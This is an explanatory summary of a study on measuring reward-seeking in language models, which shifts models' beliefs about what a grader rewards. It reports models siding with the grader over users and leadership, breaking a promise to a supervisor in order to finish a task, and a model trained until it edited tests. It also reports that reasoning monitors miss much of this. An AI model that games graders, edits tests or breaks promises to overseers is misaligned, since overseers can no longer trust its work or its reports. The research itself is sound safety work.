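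In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

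1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. In one set, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotes in Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on this set, and another copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used double quotes.

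If the rates are p when the grader prefers double quotes and q when the leadership does, the measure is

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)).

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The two preferences have to conflict, because a model that learned only what the grader likes might otherwise infer that users like it too.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, on average across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

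In the next experiment, the disputed preference was honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as holding the opposite preference.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
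|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the documents said the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high for the early checkpoint and about 68 times as high for the late one. The late checkpoint's large change came from the documents about honesty, which made it break fewer promises. The documents about finishing did not teach it to break promises, since its rate of 87% was close to its rate before fine-tuning.

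Training that rewards cheating also seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it learned to edit the tests. Liu and colleagues used the original gpt-oss-120b as their reference judge. On one choice of coding style, swapping the grader's preference changed the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the test-editing version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the change rose only from 2 points to 15.

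The evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from one run, mostly on short coding tasks. The documents described an automated code grader, so the study does not show how models behave toward a language-model judge. The fine-tuning could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model might only mean that the documents failed to instill those beliefs.

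Reading a model's reasoning would not catch every case. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of that model's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.
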